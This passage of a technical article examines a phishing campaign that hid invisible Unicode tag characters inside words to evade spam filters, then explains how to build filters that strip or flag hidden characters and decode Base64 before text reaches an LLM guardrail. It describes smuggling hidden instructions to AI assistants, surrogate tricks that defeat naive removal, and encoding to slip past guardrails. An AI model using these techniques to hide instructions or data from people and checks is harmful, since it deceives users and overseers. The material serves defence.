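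Press reports also differ on the peak. TNW points out that Microsoft gives both 11 and 26 February, but the chart with the earlier date covers only the weeks just before and after the campaign began, so both can be correct. TNW also says that weekday volumes stayed between 1 and 2.37 million for about three months, but Microsoft gives that range only for the first phase. A fall of 80% would leave roughly 200,000 to 470,000 messages per weekday by late March. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、1日230万件のフィッシングメールを検出 「見えないUnicode文字」でフィルター回避* (2026) also dates the start of the decline to about mid-March.

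Even the reduced volume was large. For comparison, an automated fraud campaign that Microsoft (2026) highlighted in the second quarter of the year reached just over 67,000 users.

The tag-character messages nearly stopped on weekends and returned to full volume on Mondays. Microsoft considers this typical of scheduled bulk sending. The pattern helps group messages into one campaign, but it is weak evidence of fraud because many honest businesses also schedule their marketing for weekdays. A large email provider can also see the pattern much more easily than a company that receives a few dozen of the messages.

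### A hidden message and a split word

The sender of the phishing emails placed a single tag character, the invisible counterpart of a space, inside a word that a filter might associate with spam. In Microsoft's example, "funding" became fun⟨U+E0020⟩ding. The character didn't encode a hidden message, unlike the tag characters in the attack on Copilot, which spelled out the private data that Rehberger wanted to steal.

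| | Hidden message | Split word |
|---|---|---|
| What the tag characters contain | Text, with one character for each letter | No text, only a separator |
| What the attacker wants | The model reads something the person can't see | The person reads something the filter can't match |
| Length of each run | Often dozens of characters | One character |
| Effect of deleting them | The message disappears | The word becomes whole again |

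Microsoft acknowledges that splitting words isn't strictly ASCII smuggling, although its title uses the term. The difference matters when choosing a detector. A detector that decodes tag characters and searches the result for suspicious instructions would find only spaces in these emails. Rehberger's scanner for agent skills wouldn't give its most serious warning, which requires a run of more than ten tag characters. Microsoft's rule caught the campaign because it flagged even one tag character, whatever it decoded to.

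This breadth also created a problem for the rule's original purpose. If an email with a real prompt injection had arrived on 9 February, it would have been among 1.3 million flagged messages, and Microsoft reports examining only a sample. An operator with a similar rule could sort flagged messages by the length of their tag-character runs. Messages with long runs that decode to words would go to the team that handles prompt injection, and those with single tag characters inside words would go to the spam team.

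The effect on a literal search is easy to see in the stored bytes:

| Text | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|
| funding | 66 75 6E 64 69 6E 67 |
| fun⟨U+E0020⟩ding | 66 75 6E F3 A0 80 A0 64 69 6E 67 |

As with the zero-width space inside "cat", the extra bytes prevent a search for "funding" from matching unless the filter deletes the invisible character first.

Many modern filters use a trained classifier instead of a word list. The classifier may have learned to associate the token "funding" with loan spam, but a tag character inside the word can make the tokeniser split it into "fun" and "ding" or, according to Microsoft, into rare or unknown fragments.

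Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simple classifier starts at −3 and adds a weight for each unit it recognises. "Funding" adds 2, "credit" adds 1.2 and "approved" adds 1. The classifier converts the total s into a probability that the email is spam:

P(spam) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

| Version of the email | Total | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| "Funding" intact | 1.2 | 77% |
| "Funding" split, tag character has no weight | −0.8 | 31% |
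| "Funding" split, tag character has a weight of 5 | 4.2 | 99% |

In the second row, "fun" and "ding" add nothing because they have little to do with money. A classifier that has never seen a tag character gives it no weight either, so the email looks more innocent than before. Once the classifier learns that the character appears mostly in phishing, the same trick makes the email look far more suspicious.

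Microsoft thinks trained classifiers were a more valuable target for the attacker than keyword filters. This is plausible, but Microsoft doesn't report testing a classifier on the same messages with and without the tag characters, so the size of the effect on any real filter is unknown.

Splitting words with invisible characters is an old method. The SANS Internet Storm Center says phishing emails quite commonly contain invisible characters in the body, but it found a subject line split with soft hyphens unusual. Microsoft says the use of tag characters and the scale are new in this campaign.

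Microsoft also suggests that attackers learned about tag characters from AI security research. Attackers do sometimes pick up techniques from researchers. Juniper describes a phishing attack that used an invisible encoding exactly as a researcher had posted it on X in October 2024, which is good evidence of copying. The loan campaign's use of tag characters is weaker evidence of copying, because a spammer could also have found them by trying invisible characters from the Unicode tables.

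### When a rare character is enough evidence

Microsoft calls tag characters a "high-confidence signal" because they rarely appear in ordinary mail. It doesn't publish how many harmless messages it checked, so the false positive rate can't be calculated. But even if Defender handled only a hypothetical 100 million harmless emails a day, 21,000 false alarms would be a rate of about 0.02%.

The rule's precision depends on how many attackers are using the character. During the campaign, finance-themed senders accounted for about 96% of the flagged messages. Most of the rest came from gateways and personal mailbox providers, which Microsoft considers unrelated to the campaign. Before 9 February, most hits were harmless, so the rule had low precision.

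The uncertain baseline matters more on quiet days. Mynavi News reports activity of several thousand messages a day or fewer after 15 May. If the campaign sent 2,000 messages in a day, the rule's precision would be about 9% with 21,000 harmless hits (2,000 out of 23,000) and 40% with 3,000.

Blocking every email with a tag character might therefore have been reasonable in February but excessive in June, when it could have stopped more forwarded and test messages than phishing. A filter can instead raise the message's spam score, so that blocking depends on the combined evidence. An operator can choose how much to raise it by testing the rule on stored mail.

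Defender's customers can't easily use Microsoft's own search tool to find tag characters in the body of a message, because the table of email events that Microsoft suggests searching doesn't include the body. Microsoft offers queries based on the sender's details instead.

### The senders behind the messages

On 9 February the rule flagged messages from 148 domains with finance-themed names such as guardiangrowthfunding and digitalcapitalboost. Microsoft lists the 20 busiest, whose names the sender assembled from 28 words. Those 20 domains sent about 448,000 messages, roughly a third of that day's total. The busiest sent 30,442, so blocking any one domain would have stopped at most a little over 2% of the day's messages, and the sender kept replacing the domains.

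The sender distributed the emails through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing platform. The sender address that recipients saw contained the finance-themed domain, but most of the envelope addresses, which mail servers use for delivery, followed a format typical of the platform. ActiveCampaign also replaced the links in each email with links through its own tracking domains. A filter that checked the reputation of the link or the sending server would therefore find a service that many honest companies use.

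| Signal | Share of the measured campaign | Harmless mail with the same signal |
|---|---|---|
| Tag character | All, because Microsoft used it to select the messages | Gateway traffic and researchers' tests |
| Envelope address in the platform's format | About 98.5% | Mail from the platform's other customers |
| That address format or a tracking link | About 99.8% | Mail from the platform's other customers |
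| One block of 256 network addresses | About 92% in two measured weeks | Newsletters sent through the same block |

The last three signals match nearly all of the campaign's messages but would be poor reasons on their own to block a message. For a precise rule, Microsoft recommends looking for tag characters together with finance-themed sender names, then using the platform details as supporting evidence.

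The query Microsoft published for customers can't use the tag characters. It requires three finance or brand words next to each other in the sender's domain. The word list includes "fund" and "loan" but not "funding", "loans", "your" or "our", so the query misses five of the 20 domains Microsoft lists, including advancefundingboost and ourbusinessloans. Adding those four words would catch all five. Microsoft warns that its queries are only starting points.

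ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system gives the same verdict on a message with or without invisible characters, and that it treats heavy use of them as suspicious. That would prevent the characters from helping the sender get past moderation, but it wouldn't stop a loan offer that the system would have accepted in plain text. The sender still got millions of messages through the platform.

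### What the 99% figure measures

Microsoft says other layers of Defender flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. These layers check the reputation of senders, network addresses, links and domains, look for brand impersonation and failed authentication, and classify the content. Defender can also render an email as an image and read the text with optical character recognition (OCR). The image shows "funding" as the recipient sees it, so the invisible character doesn't affect what OCR reads.

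Unusually, Microsoft could check how many of the messages the other layers had missed, because the tag-character rule had found them by a separate method. The result applies only to messages with tag characters, so it doesn't show how well Defender caught the rest of the campaign.

TNW concludes that the evasion failed. Microsoft's evidence supports this for most of the messages, but 1% of the peak volume is about 23,700 emails in a day. Microsoft doesn't say whether the tag-character rule caught the messages that the other layers missed, or how many reached an inbox. It also doesn't give the detection rate for similar loan emails without tag characters, so it's unclear whether the characters helped the sender a little, made no difference or made the messages easier to catch.

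The layers may not have been fully independent of the tag-character rule either. Microsoft identified this group of finance-themed domains by investigating the rule's hits, and it tracks and blocks them as they change. Some later detections based on domain reputation could therefore have depended indirectly on the tag characters. A breakdown of the 99% by date or layer would help settle this, but the report doesn't give one.

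All these figures come from Microsoft's data about a product it sells, and they don't cover mail that other providers handled. TNW, HotHardware, Mynavi News and ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* take their figures for the tag-character phase from Microsoft, so they don't independently confirm its data. A smaller provider without Defender's reputation data or OCR shouldn't assume that its own filter would have caught 99%. It can test this by sending itself emails with and without the characters and comparing the verdicts.

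### A campaign that began without tag characters

Fortra, an email security company, had reported on the wider campaign in September 2025, about five months before Microsoft's rule detected the jump. According to TNW, the sender was then using ActiveCampaign to send AI-generated phishing emails to applicants for US Small Business Administration loans. Microsoft connected its findings to Fortra's and says the campaign continued after the sender mostly stopped using tag characters.

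The sharp drop after 15 May therefore marks a change of method rather than the end of the campaign. A defender who relied only on the tag-character rule would have missed the earlier phase and might have thought the threat was over in June. Microsoft's query for sender names and envelope addresses doesn't depend on tag characters, so it had a better chance of finding the later messages, at least until the sender changed the names and addresses too.

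Less has been published about what happened to people who clicked the links. Microsoft calls the campaign phishing and says the loan offers resemble lures that often lead to fraud or stolen passwords, but it doesn't report where the links led. The email security company IRONSCALES describes a separate mailing that used the Small Business Administration's name to send people to a private lender's application page. Some loan emails may therefore be deceptive marketing rather than attempts to steal passwords. They would still be worth filtering, but an analyst would need to follow the links safely to know whether a recipient's account was at risk.

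Fortra's later research on a different kind of phishing gives an independent reason to combine signals. Help Net Security's *Hackers disguise phishing as promising business opportunities* (2026) reports that malicious emails mentioning a request for quotation, an ordinary request for a price, increased twelvefold in about a year. The emails came from 664 domains, and Fortra researcher Cadence Riddle said blocklists and sender reputation were useful but "cannot be the sole basis for detection". The opening email often contains only a short business question, and the attacker sends the link after the recipient replies. A filter that checks the opening email for invisible characters or dangerous links may find neither, so it also has to examine later messages.

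## Building a filter for hidden characters and encoded text

Microsoft's email rule only had to flag messages that contained tag characters. An AI application also has to decide which text to give its guardrail and its model. The simplest approach is to delete the characters before anything else reads the message. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, provides Java and Python code for this. Its example is an email assistant that deletes a user's inbox because of an instruction the user can't see.

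The code suits an application whose users mostly write in English. An application with users in many languages needs more rules, because other invisible characters can also hide text, and some of them are part of correct spelling in some languages.

### Is one pass of removal enough?

AWS first examines a function that it says people commonly propose online. The function goes through the text once and keeps only the characters outside the tag block. One pass can fail in Java because of how the language stores text.

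Java divides text into units of 16 bits. A code point above U+FFFF doesn't fit into one unit, so Java stores it as two, a high surrogate followed by a low surrogate. The tag character U+E0001 becomes DB40 DC01. Suppose an attacker sends these four units:

DB40 DB40 DC01 DC01

The function deletes the middle two surrogates because they form a tag character. It keeps the outer two because an unpaired surrogate isn't a tag character. The deletion puts the outer two next to each other, where they form U+E0001 again.

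AWS's Java version repeats the removal until the text stops changing, and it also deletes loose surrogates. Either change would defeat this trick. One pass is enough if it removes loose surrogates along with the tag characters, because nothing is left that could combine. AWS also removes loose surrogates because many models can join two adjacent ones themselves. Its Python version uses a single pass because Python doesn't store characters as pairs.

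The code needs two corrections before reuse. The Java check for unpaired surrogates tests only the last 16 bits of each code point. U+2D800, a rare Chinese character, ends in the same 16 bits as the surrogate D800, so the function deletes it. It also deletes every other code point from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF and all those from U+1D800 to U+1DFFF, a range that includes symbols for writing sign languages. Comparing the whole code point with the surrogate range fixes this. The Python sample has a Java-style comment marker and won't run until it is changed to `#`.

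Customers of Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, can also define a "denied topic" with a short description and sample phrases. Bedrock then detects or blocks messages that match. It doesn't clean them, so a customer who types a Scottish flag emoji might get a refusal. One of AWS's two suggested topics also has the wrong samples. For instance, the pair DB40 DD41 is U+E0141, a variation selector, not a tag character. AWS advises testing denied topics for false positives. Comparing code points detects hidden characters more predictably than matching messages to a topic description.

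### Which characters to remove, keep or flag

Cisco publishes a Python function much like AWS's and warns that handling tag characters won't stop other ways of disguising text. Embrace The Red shows that any two invisible characters can encode hidden data, so a filter has to cover all the common ones.

Deleting all of them would damage ordinary text, though. The Unicode Standard's chapter *Special Areas and Format Characters* warns against "blind filtering" of joiners because they can affect spelling, most notably in the scripts of India. The rules below are a starting point for a multilingual application.

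| Class | Code points | Legitimate use | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | U+E0000–U+E007F | Flags of England, Scotland and Wales | Keep the three exact flag sequences; remove and flag the rest |
| Zero-width non-joiner and joiner | U+200C, U+200D | Persian, Indic scripts, combined emoji such as families | Keep in those contexts; remove elsewhere |
| Zero-width space | U+200B | Possible line breaks in Thai, Khmer, Myanmar and Japanese | Keep between letters of those scripts; remove elsewhere |
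| Word joiner and byte order mark | U+2060, U+FEFF | Preventing a line break; marking the start of a file | Remove |
| Invisible mathematical operators | U+2061–U+2064 | Formulas | Remove, except in mathematical documents |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00–U+FE0F, U+E0100–U+E01EF, and a few for Mongolian | Plain or coloured emoji; variant forms of Chinese, Japanese and Mongolian characters | Keep one after a character it is listed with; remove and flag the rest |
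| Direction controls | U+061C, U+200E–U+200F, U+202A–U+202E, U+2066–U+2069 | Arabic or Hebrew mixed with other scripts | Keep in such text, with pairs intact; flag the overrides U+202D and U+202E |
| Soft hyphen | U+00AD | A place where a long word may break | Remove; flag several in one word |
| Look-alike letters | No single range | Russian, Greek and other languages | Keep; flag words that mix alphabets |
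| Loose surrogates | U+D800–U+DFFF | None | Replace with U+FFFD, the replacement character |

The rule for variation selectors can be strict because the Unicode Consortium publishes every combination that has an effect, in three official lists. Deleting a selector that isn't part of a listed pair leaves the text on screen unchanged. A valid sequence has exactly one selector after the visible character, so consecutive selectors are never legitimate.

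Direction controls need more care because several of them come in pairs, one to start a change of direction and one to end it. If a filter deletes only one of the two, it can scramble the order of an Arabic sentence on screen. The same can happen when an application splits a document between the two for its search index.

The annotation characters U+FFF9 to U+FFFB, which mark an explanatory note attached to a piece of text, are rarer and easier to mishandle. According to the Unicode Consortium, removing only the markers mixes the note into the main text and can reverse its meaning. A filter should either keep both the markers and the note or remove both.

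The filter replaces the code points in the last row of the table instead of deleting them. The Unicode Consortium recommends this for noncharacters, code points it has permanently reserved for internal use, because deleting them can create security problems. If a noncharacter splits "password", a guardrail may miss the word, and a later component that deletes the noncharacter will restore the word for the model. The same could happen with any deletion in the table, so the application must finish all deletions before the guardrail runs.

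Look-alike letters can't be removed without destroying real words. Unicode's list of them, which covers 6,565 characters according to *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, is meant for comparing strings. In the procedure paultendo describes in *confusable detection without nfkc*, a program splits accented letters into their parts, deletes ignorable characters and replaces each remaining character with a standard look-alike. If two strings then match, they look the same. For example, "bank" spelled with a Cyrillic а matches the ordinary English word.

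The model should not receive the text after its lookalike characters are converted to Latin letters, because the conversion turns real text into nonsense. The Russian word сор, meaning litter, becomes "cop". A filter that searched the converted text for English words would also raise false alarms on Russian text. Flagging only words that mix alphabets would avoid flagging сор, which is entirely Cyrillic, but some mixed words are normal. The abbreviation for micrometre, for example, often combines the Greek letter μ with a Latin m.

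The character tables need regular updates as Unicode grows. Many programs get theirs from ICU, an open-source library for handling the world's languages. Version 79 supports Unicode 18, according to the Unicode Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026).

### What normalisation changes and leaves in place

Programming languages usually have a built-in function for normalising text, and it's easy to assume that this removes invisible characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms, which mostly deal with characters that have several spellings:

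| Form | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | Splits combined characters into their parts | Ç becomes C and a separate cedilla |
| NFC | Splits them, then recombines them where possible | C and a separate cedilla become Ç |
| NFKD | Does the same as NFD and replaces formatting variants with plain characters | The single character ﬁ becomes f and i |
| NFKC | Does the same as NFKD, then recombines characters where possible | Full-width ｆｕｎｄ becomes fund |

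None of the four Unicode normalisation forms removes tag characters, zero-width characters, variation selectors, direction controls or soft hyphens, and none converts a Cyrillic а to a Latin a. One invisible character, the combining grapheme joiner (U+034F), is used to stop normalisation from reordering accents.

A separate Unicode operation, NFKC_Casefold, applies the NFKC replacements, converts capitals to lower case and deletes every code point that Unicode classes as ignorable by default. The deleted characters include the non-joiner that Persian needs, so the operation is useful for matching words but unsuitable for text that a model will read.

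NFKC can also change meaning. It turns a superscript 5 into an ordinary 5, so 2⁵ becomes 25. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC or NFKD "blindly" to arbitrary text. A safer design gives the model NFC text and checks a second copy, normalized with NFKC_Casefold, against the keyword lists. NFC is also fast to apply, because much text is already in that form and a program can check this quickly.

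The filter should also remove zero-width spaces before it normalises the text. If a zero-width space separates an e from its accent, NFC can't combine them, and a filter that normalises first will produce text that changes again the next time it runs. A simple test for the whole filter is to check that cleaning a string twice gives the same result as cleaning it once. The one-pass function would fail this test on AWS's four surrogates, which belong in the automatic tests that Embrace The Red recommends for every application.

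An operator who also checks for look-alikes can get conflicting results, because Unicode's look-alike list and NFKC map some characters to different letters. paultendo counts 31 of these, including the old long s (ſ), which becomes f on the list and s under NFKC. Such cases are rare, but a keyword and the text it's compared with should always go through the same steps.

### Three examples

The first example is the Welsh flag emoji, a black flag followed by the region code "gbwls" and an end tag:

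U+1F3F4 U+E0067 U+E0062 U+E0077 U+E006C U+E0073 U+E007F

The filter compares the whole sequence with its three permitted flags, finds an exact match and keeps it. If one letter were different, or if more tag characters followed, the filter would delete the tag characters that didn't belong to a permitted flag and raise an alert. An operator who wants no tag characters to reach the model can replace the emoji with the words "flag of Wales".

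The second is the Persian word for "a letter", which has a zero-width non-joiner in fifth place:

U+0646 U+0627 U+0645 U+0647 U+200C U+0627 U+06CC

Most Persian letters join to their neighbours, and the non-joiner keeps two of them apart. The Unicode Consortium's security standard lists limited contexts in which names and identifiers may contain joiners, and a filter can apply similar rules to whole sentences. Removing the non-joiner here would change the word's meaning to "names of". The filter keeps it because the letters on either side would otherwise join.

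The third is "funding" from the loan emails, with the tag character U+E0020 inserted after "fun". The filter deletes the tag character because no black flag emoji comes before it. This restores the word, and the filter records an alert.

| Treatment | Welsh flag | Persian word | Split "funding" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC or NFKC | Unchanged | Unchanged | Still split |
| NFKC_Casefold | Plain black flag | Becomes "names of" | Restored |
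| AWS's removal code | Plain black flag | Unchanged | Restored |
| Rules with context | Unchanged | Unchanged | Restored and flagged |

AWS reasonably considers the loss of a few flags acceptable for most businesses. Its code does well on these three strings only because a tag character split the word "funding". If the sender had used a zero-width space instead, the code would have left it split.

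Context rules require more code and tests, and they still let an attacker hide a little data in the choice of which permitted characters to include. An application that accepts only English can avoid both problems by deleting all invisible characters.

### Where to put the filter

The filter has to run on all text that enters the model's input, including user messages, retrieved documents, web pages, file names, tool descriptions, tool results and text extracted from images. Schwarz notes that developers commonly assume text extracted from images is neutral, when it can contain instructions like any other input.

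For each piece of text, the application should:

1. Convert any codes from the source's own format into characters.
2. Save the raw text.
3. Apply the removal rules, then NFC.
4. Send the cleaned text to the guardrail.
5. Send the same cleaned text to the model.

The first step is to convert character codes into the characters they represent. A web page can contain an invisible character as a visible code such as "&#x200B;", which a search for the character itself won't match. If the application converts these codes after filtering, the invisible characters come back. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, researchers posted 130 invisible characters on four websites. All 130 survived, but Reddit's page source contained all of them as codes, and LinkedIn's contained 105 as codes.

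Results vary even more for PDFs. When the same researchers extracted text with a common program, they recovered 20 of the 130 characters if the PDF used one font and two if it used another. Copying the text by hand recovered 19 in Chrome and none in Firefox. An analyst who copies a suspicious passage out of Firefox may therefore find nothing, even though the application's extraction program passed hidden characters to the model.

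Steps 4 and 5 must use the same text. According to Schwarz, attackers can often get past filters and classifiers by rewording or disguising text, and studies have found that guardrails miss harmful text when its characters have been altered. If the guardrail checks the cleaned version but the model gets the original, the guardrail hasn't checked the text that the model receives.

Joining cleaned texts can cause new problems. The Unicode Consortium points out that joining two normalised strings can produce one that is not normalised, for instance when the second begins with an accent that belongs on the last letter of the first. In Java, a high surrogate at the end of one text can also combine with a low surrogate at the start of the next, if an earlier step left them in. A final check of the complete input catches both problems. Cutting text does not undo normalisation, because any part of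 a normalised string is also normalised.

When an operator first installs the filter, the company's search index may already hold thousands of documents that the application read months earlier. Schwarz warns that saved material can re-enter processing without a new check. The operator should clean the index at installation and again after any change to the filter's rules.

The application should filter the model's answers in the same way before displaying them or passing them to a tool. Tag characters have few legitimate uses in an answer outside flag emoji, so finding them elsewhere justifies an alert. The filter should also decode URLs in an answer, because hidden characters in a link may be percent-encoded. If the application streams its answers, it has to hold back the last few characters until it can determine whether they are part of a permitted sequence.

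Cleaned text should not overwrite the original, so an agent should apply its changes to the original file. If it changes one line in a cleaned copy and saves the whole file over the original, it may silently alter Persian or mathematical text elsewhere in the file, or erase marks that someone put there on purpose. Researchers posted the 130 characters, for example, to develop invisible watermarks that let writers prove a model was trained on their work.

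### Comparing raw and cleaned text

The difference between the raw and cleaned text is itself a detection signal. For each message, the operator can record how many characters of each class the filter removed, where they were and the length of the longest run. These numbers contain none of the user's words, so the operator can keep them even with prompt logging turned off.

| Difference | Likely explanation | Response |
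|---|---|---|
| A few soft hyphens or zero-width spaces | Text pasted from a web page | Record it |
| Single tag characters inside words | An attempt to get past a filter | Flag the message |
| A long run of tag characters or variation selectors | A hidden message or hidden data | Hold the message and decode it for an analyst |
| Invisible characters in the model's answer | A possible data leak | Withhold the answer and investigate |

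A filter that applies its exceptions before counting avoids some of the errors of simpler rules. Cisco offers a rule for YARA, a tool that searches files for byte patterns. The rule triggers on more than ten matches anywhere in a text. The Wales and England flag emoji each contain six tag characters, so a message about a match between the two teams would trigger it if it included both flags. The rule searches for the first two bytes of a tag character, which many variation selectors share, so a long list of Japanese names containing these selectors could also trigger it. It would miss a single tag character inside "funding".

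The operator can also run the guardrail on both versions and compare the verdicts. If the guardrail accepts the raw text but rejects the cleaned text, someone probably disguised the message deliberately. The second run is only needed when the two versions differ. If they differed in 1% of messages, the second run would add about 1% to the guardrail's running cost.

Analysts still need the raw text to investigate an alert. The log should store it with every invisible character written as a visible code, such as "fun⟨U+E0020⟩ding". Otherwise, the analyst may see only the word "funding", and direction controls in the message could rearrange the log entry on screen. Visible codes also reduce the risk that an analyst will paste a working hidden instruction into an AI assistant to ask what it means. Since raw messages can contain personal information, an operator might keep only those that cleaning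 changed, and delete them after a set period.

Older logs that contain only normalised text may still be useful if they recorded the original token count. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, 64 of the 130 invisible characters in the watermarking study added four tokens each, so a hidden sentence of 50 such characters would add 200 tokens to a short question. A large mismatch between the recorded count and the token count of the saved text could reveal that characters were removed.

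### Checking that the tokenisers agree

Even with identical input, the guardrail and the model may process different text if their tokenisers handle a character differently. In the watermarking study, the t5-small tokeniser ignored six invisible characters that the tokeniser of a closely related model, flan-t5-small, recognised. Inserting one of these characters into a word would split it for a model built on flan-t5-small but not for a guardrail built on t5-small.

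To test this, an operator can place each permitted character between two letters, run the string through both tokenisers and convert the tokens back into text. Both results should match the original string, even if the tokenisers divide it differently. The test is short because the filter has already removed most invisible characters, leaving only the joiners, selectors and other exceptions to check.

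Providers of proprietary models don't always publish their tokenisers, but many report the number of tokens in each request. The operator can send the string with and without the character and compare the counts. A higher count shows that the character reached the model. An equal count is inconclusive, because a tokeniser can combine the character with the preceding letter without using an extra token, as flan-t5-small did with its six characters.

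### Base64 and other visible encodings

Removing invisible characters has no effect on Base64, so the guardrail needs a decoded copy of anything the model might decode for itself.

The filter first looks for strings that might be encoded. Standard Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so the length of an encoded string is normally a multiple of four. Many ordinary words also meet this condition. "Password" has eight letters and is valid Base64, but it decodes to six bytes that aren't readable text. The filter can therefore decode each candidate and continue only if the result is readable text.

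This check works better on longer strings. A byte has 256 possible values, of which 95 are printable ASCII characters, so the chance that n random bytes all look like text is (95/256)^n.

| Length in Base64 | Decoded bytes | Chance that random data looks like text |
|---|---|---|
| 8 characters | 6 | 1 in 383 |
| 16 characters | 12 | About 1 in 147,000 |
| 24 characters | 18 | About 1 in 56 million |

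If the check requires at least 24 characters, random keys and passwords almost never pass it. The filter would miss encoded phrases of up to about 17 letters, but few useful instructions are that short. To cover languages other than English, the check should accept any valid UTF-8 text, which makes false matches somewhat more common.

The filter should limit how much it decodes, because an attacker can encode the same text several times or send a huge file to waste computing power. An operator might allow two layers of encoding and a fixed number of characters per message, and flag anything beyond that. Base64 is fairly safe to decode because the result is always shorter than the input, but compressed data can expand enormously, so the filter shouldn't decompress it without a strict cap on output size.

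Schwarz recommends treating decoded content as untrusted until the application has classified it again. The application should clean the decoded text like any other input, since it can also contain hidden characters, and then pass it to the guardrail. If the guardrail rejects it, the application should reject the whole message. The same procedure works for hexadecimal and percent-encoded text. It should also cover the model's answers, because a user can ask for a reply in Base64 to get it past the output guardrail.

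Encoded text is common in some products. Programmers paste login tokens, email attachments, small images and configuration files into coding assistants, and all of these can contain Base64. The text check excludes images because they decode to binary data, but many login tokens contain readable text.

Suppose a coding assistant receives 2,000 messages a day containing Base64, and 10 are attacks. Blocking all 2,000 stops every attack but has a precision of 0.5%. If the application instead decodes the messages and checks them with a guardrail that has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, it blocks 9 attacks and about 20 harmless messages, for a precision of 31%. A florist's chatbot might receive so little Base64 that it could block all of it without affecting its customers.

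A filter can decode only the formats on its list. A user can invent a simple code, explain it in the conversation and ask the model to apply it. The guardrail may detect the explanation, but the output check and limits on the application's tools are more reliable.

### Measuring the filter

AWS and Cisco don't give detection or false positive rates for their rules. The detection rate of a rule based on code points follows partly from its design. Such a rule finds only characters in its ranges, and it finds all of them if the text was decoded correctly. The false positive rate depends on the users, because a rule that never fires on English messages may fire constantly on Persian ones.

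An operator can estimate the false positive rate for each language by running the filter on stored messages with the flagging rules on and the deletions off. If 10,000 harmless messages produce no alerts, the rate is probably below 0.03% (a standard estimate, 3 divided by the number of messages). At a million messages a day, that could still mean up to 300 false alarms a day. People who read the language should also check a sample of the cleaned text, since a deletion that changes a word's meaning won't appear in the alert count.

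The filter can't detect an injection in plain language. Suppose an email tells the assistant, in visible English, to forward the latest invoice to a new address. The raw and cleaned versions are identical, no tokeniser loses a character, and there's nothing to decode. AWS recommends using other defences against prompt injection alongside its code. The most useful one here would be a rule in the email tool requiring the user's approval before it sends anything to an unfamiliar address.
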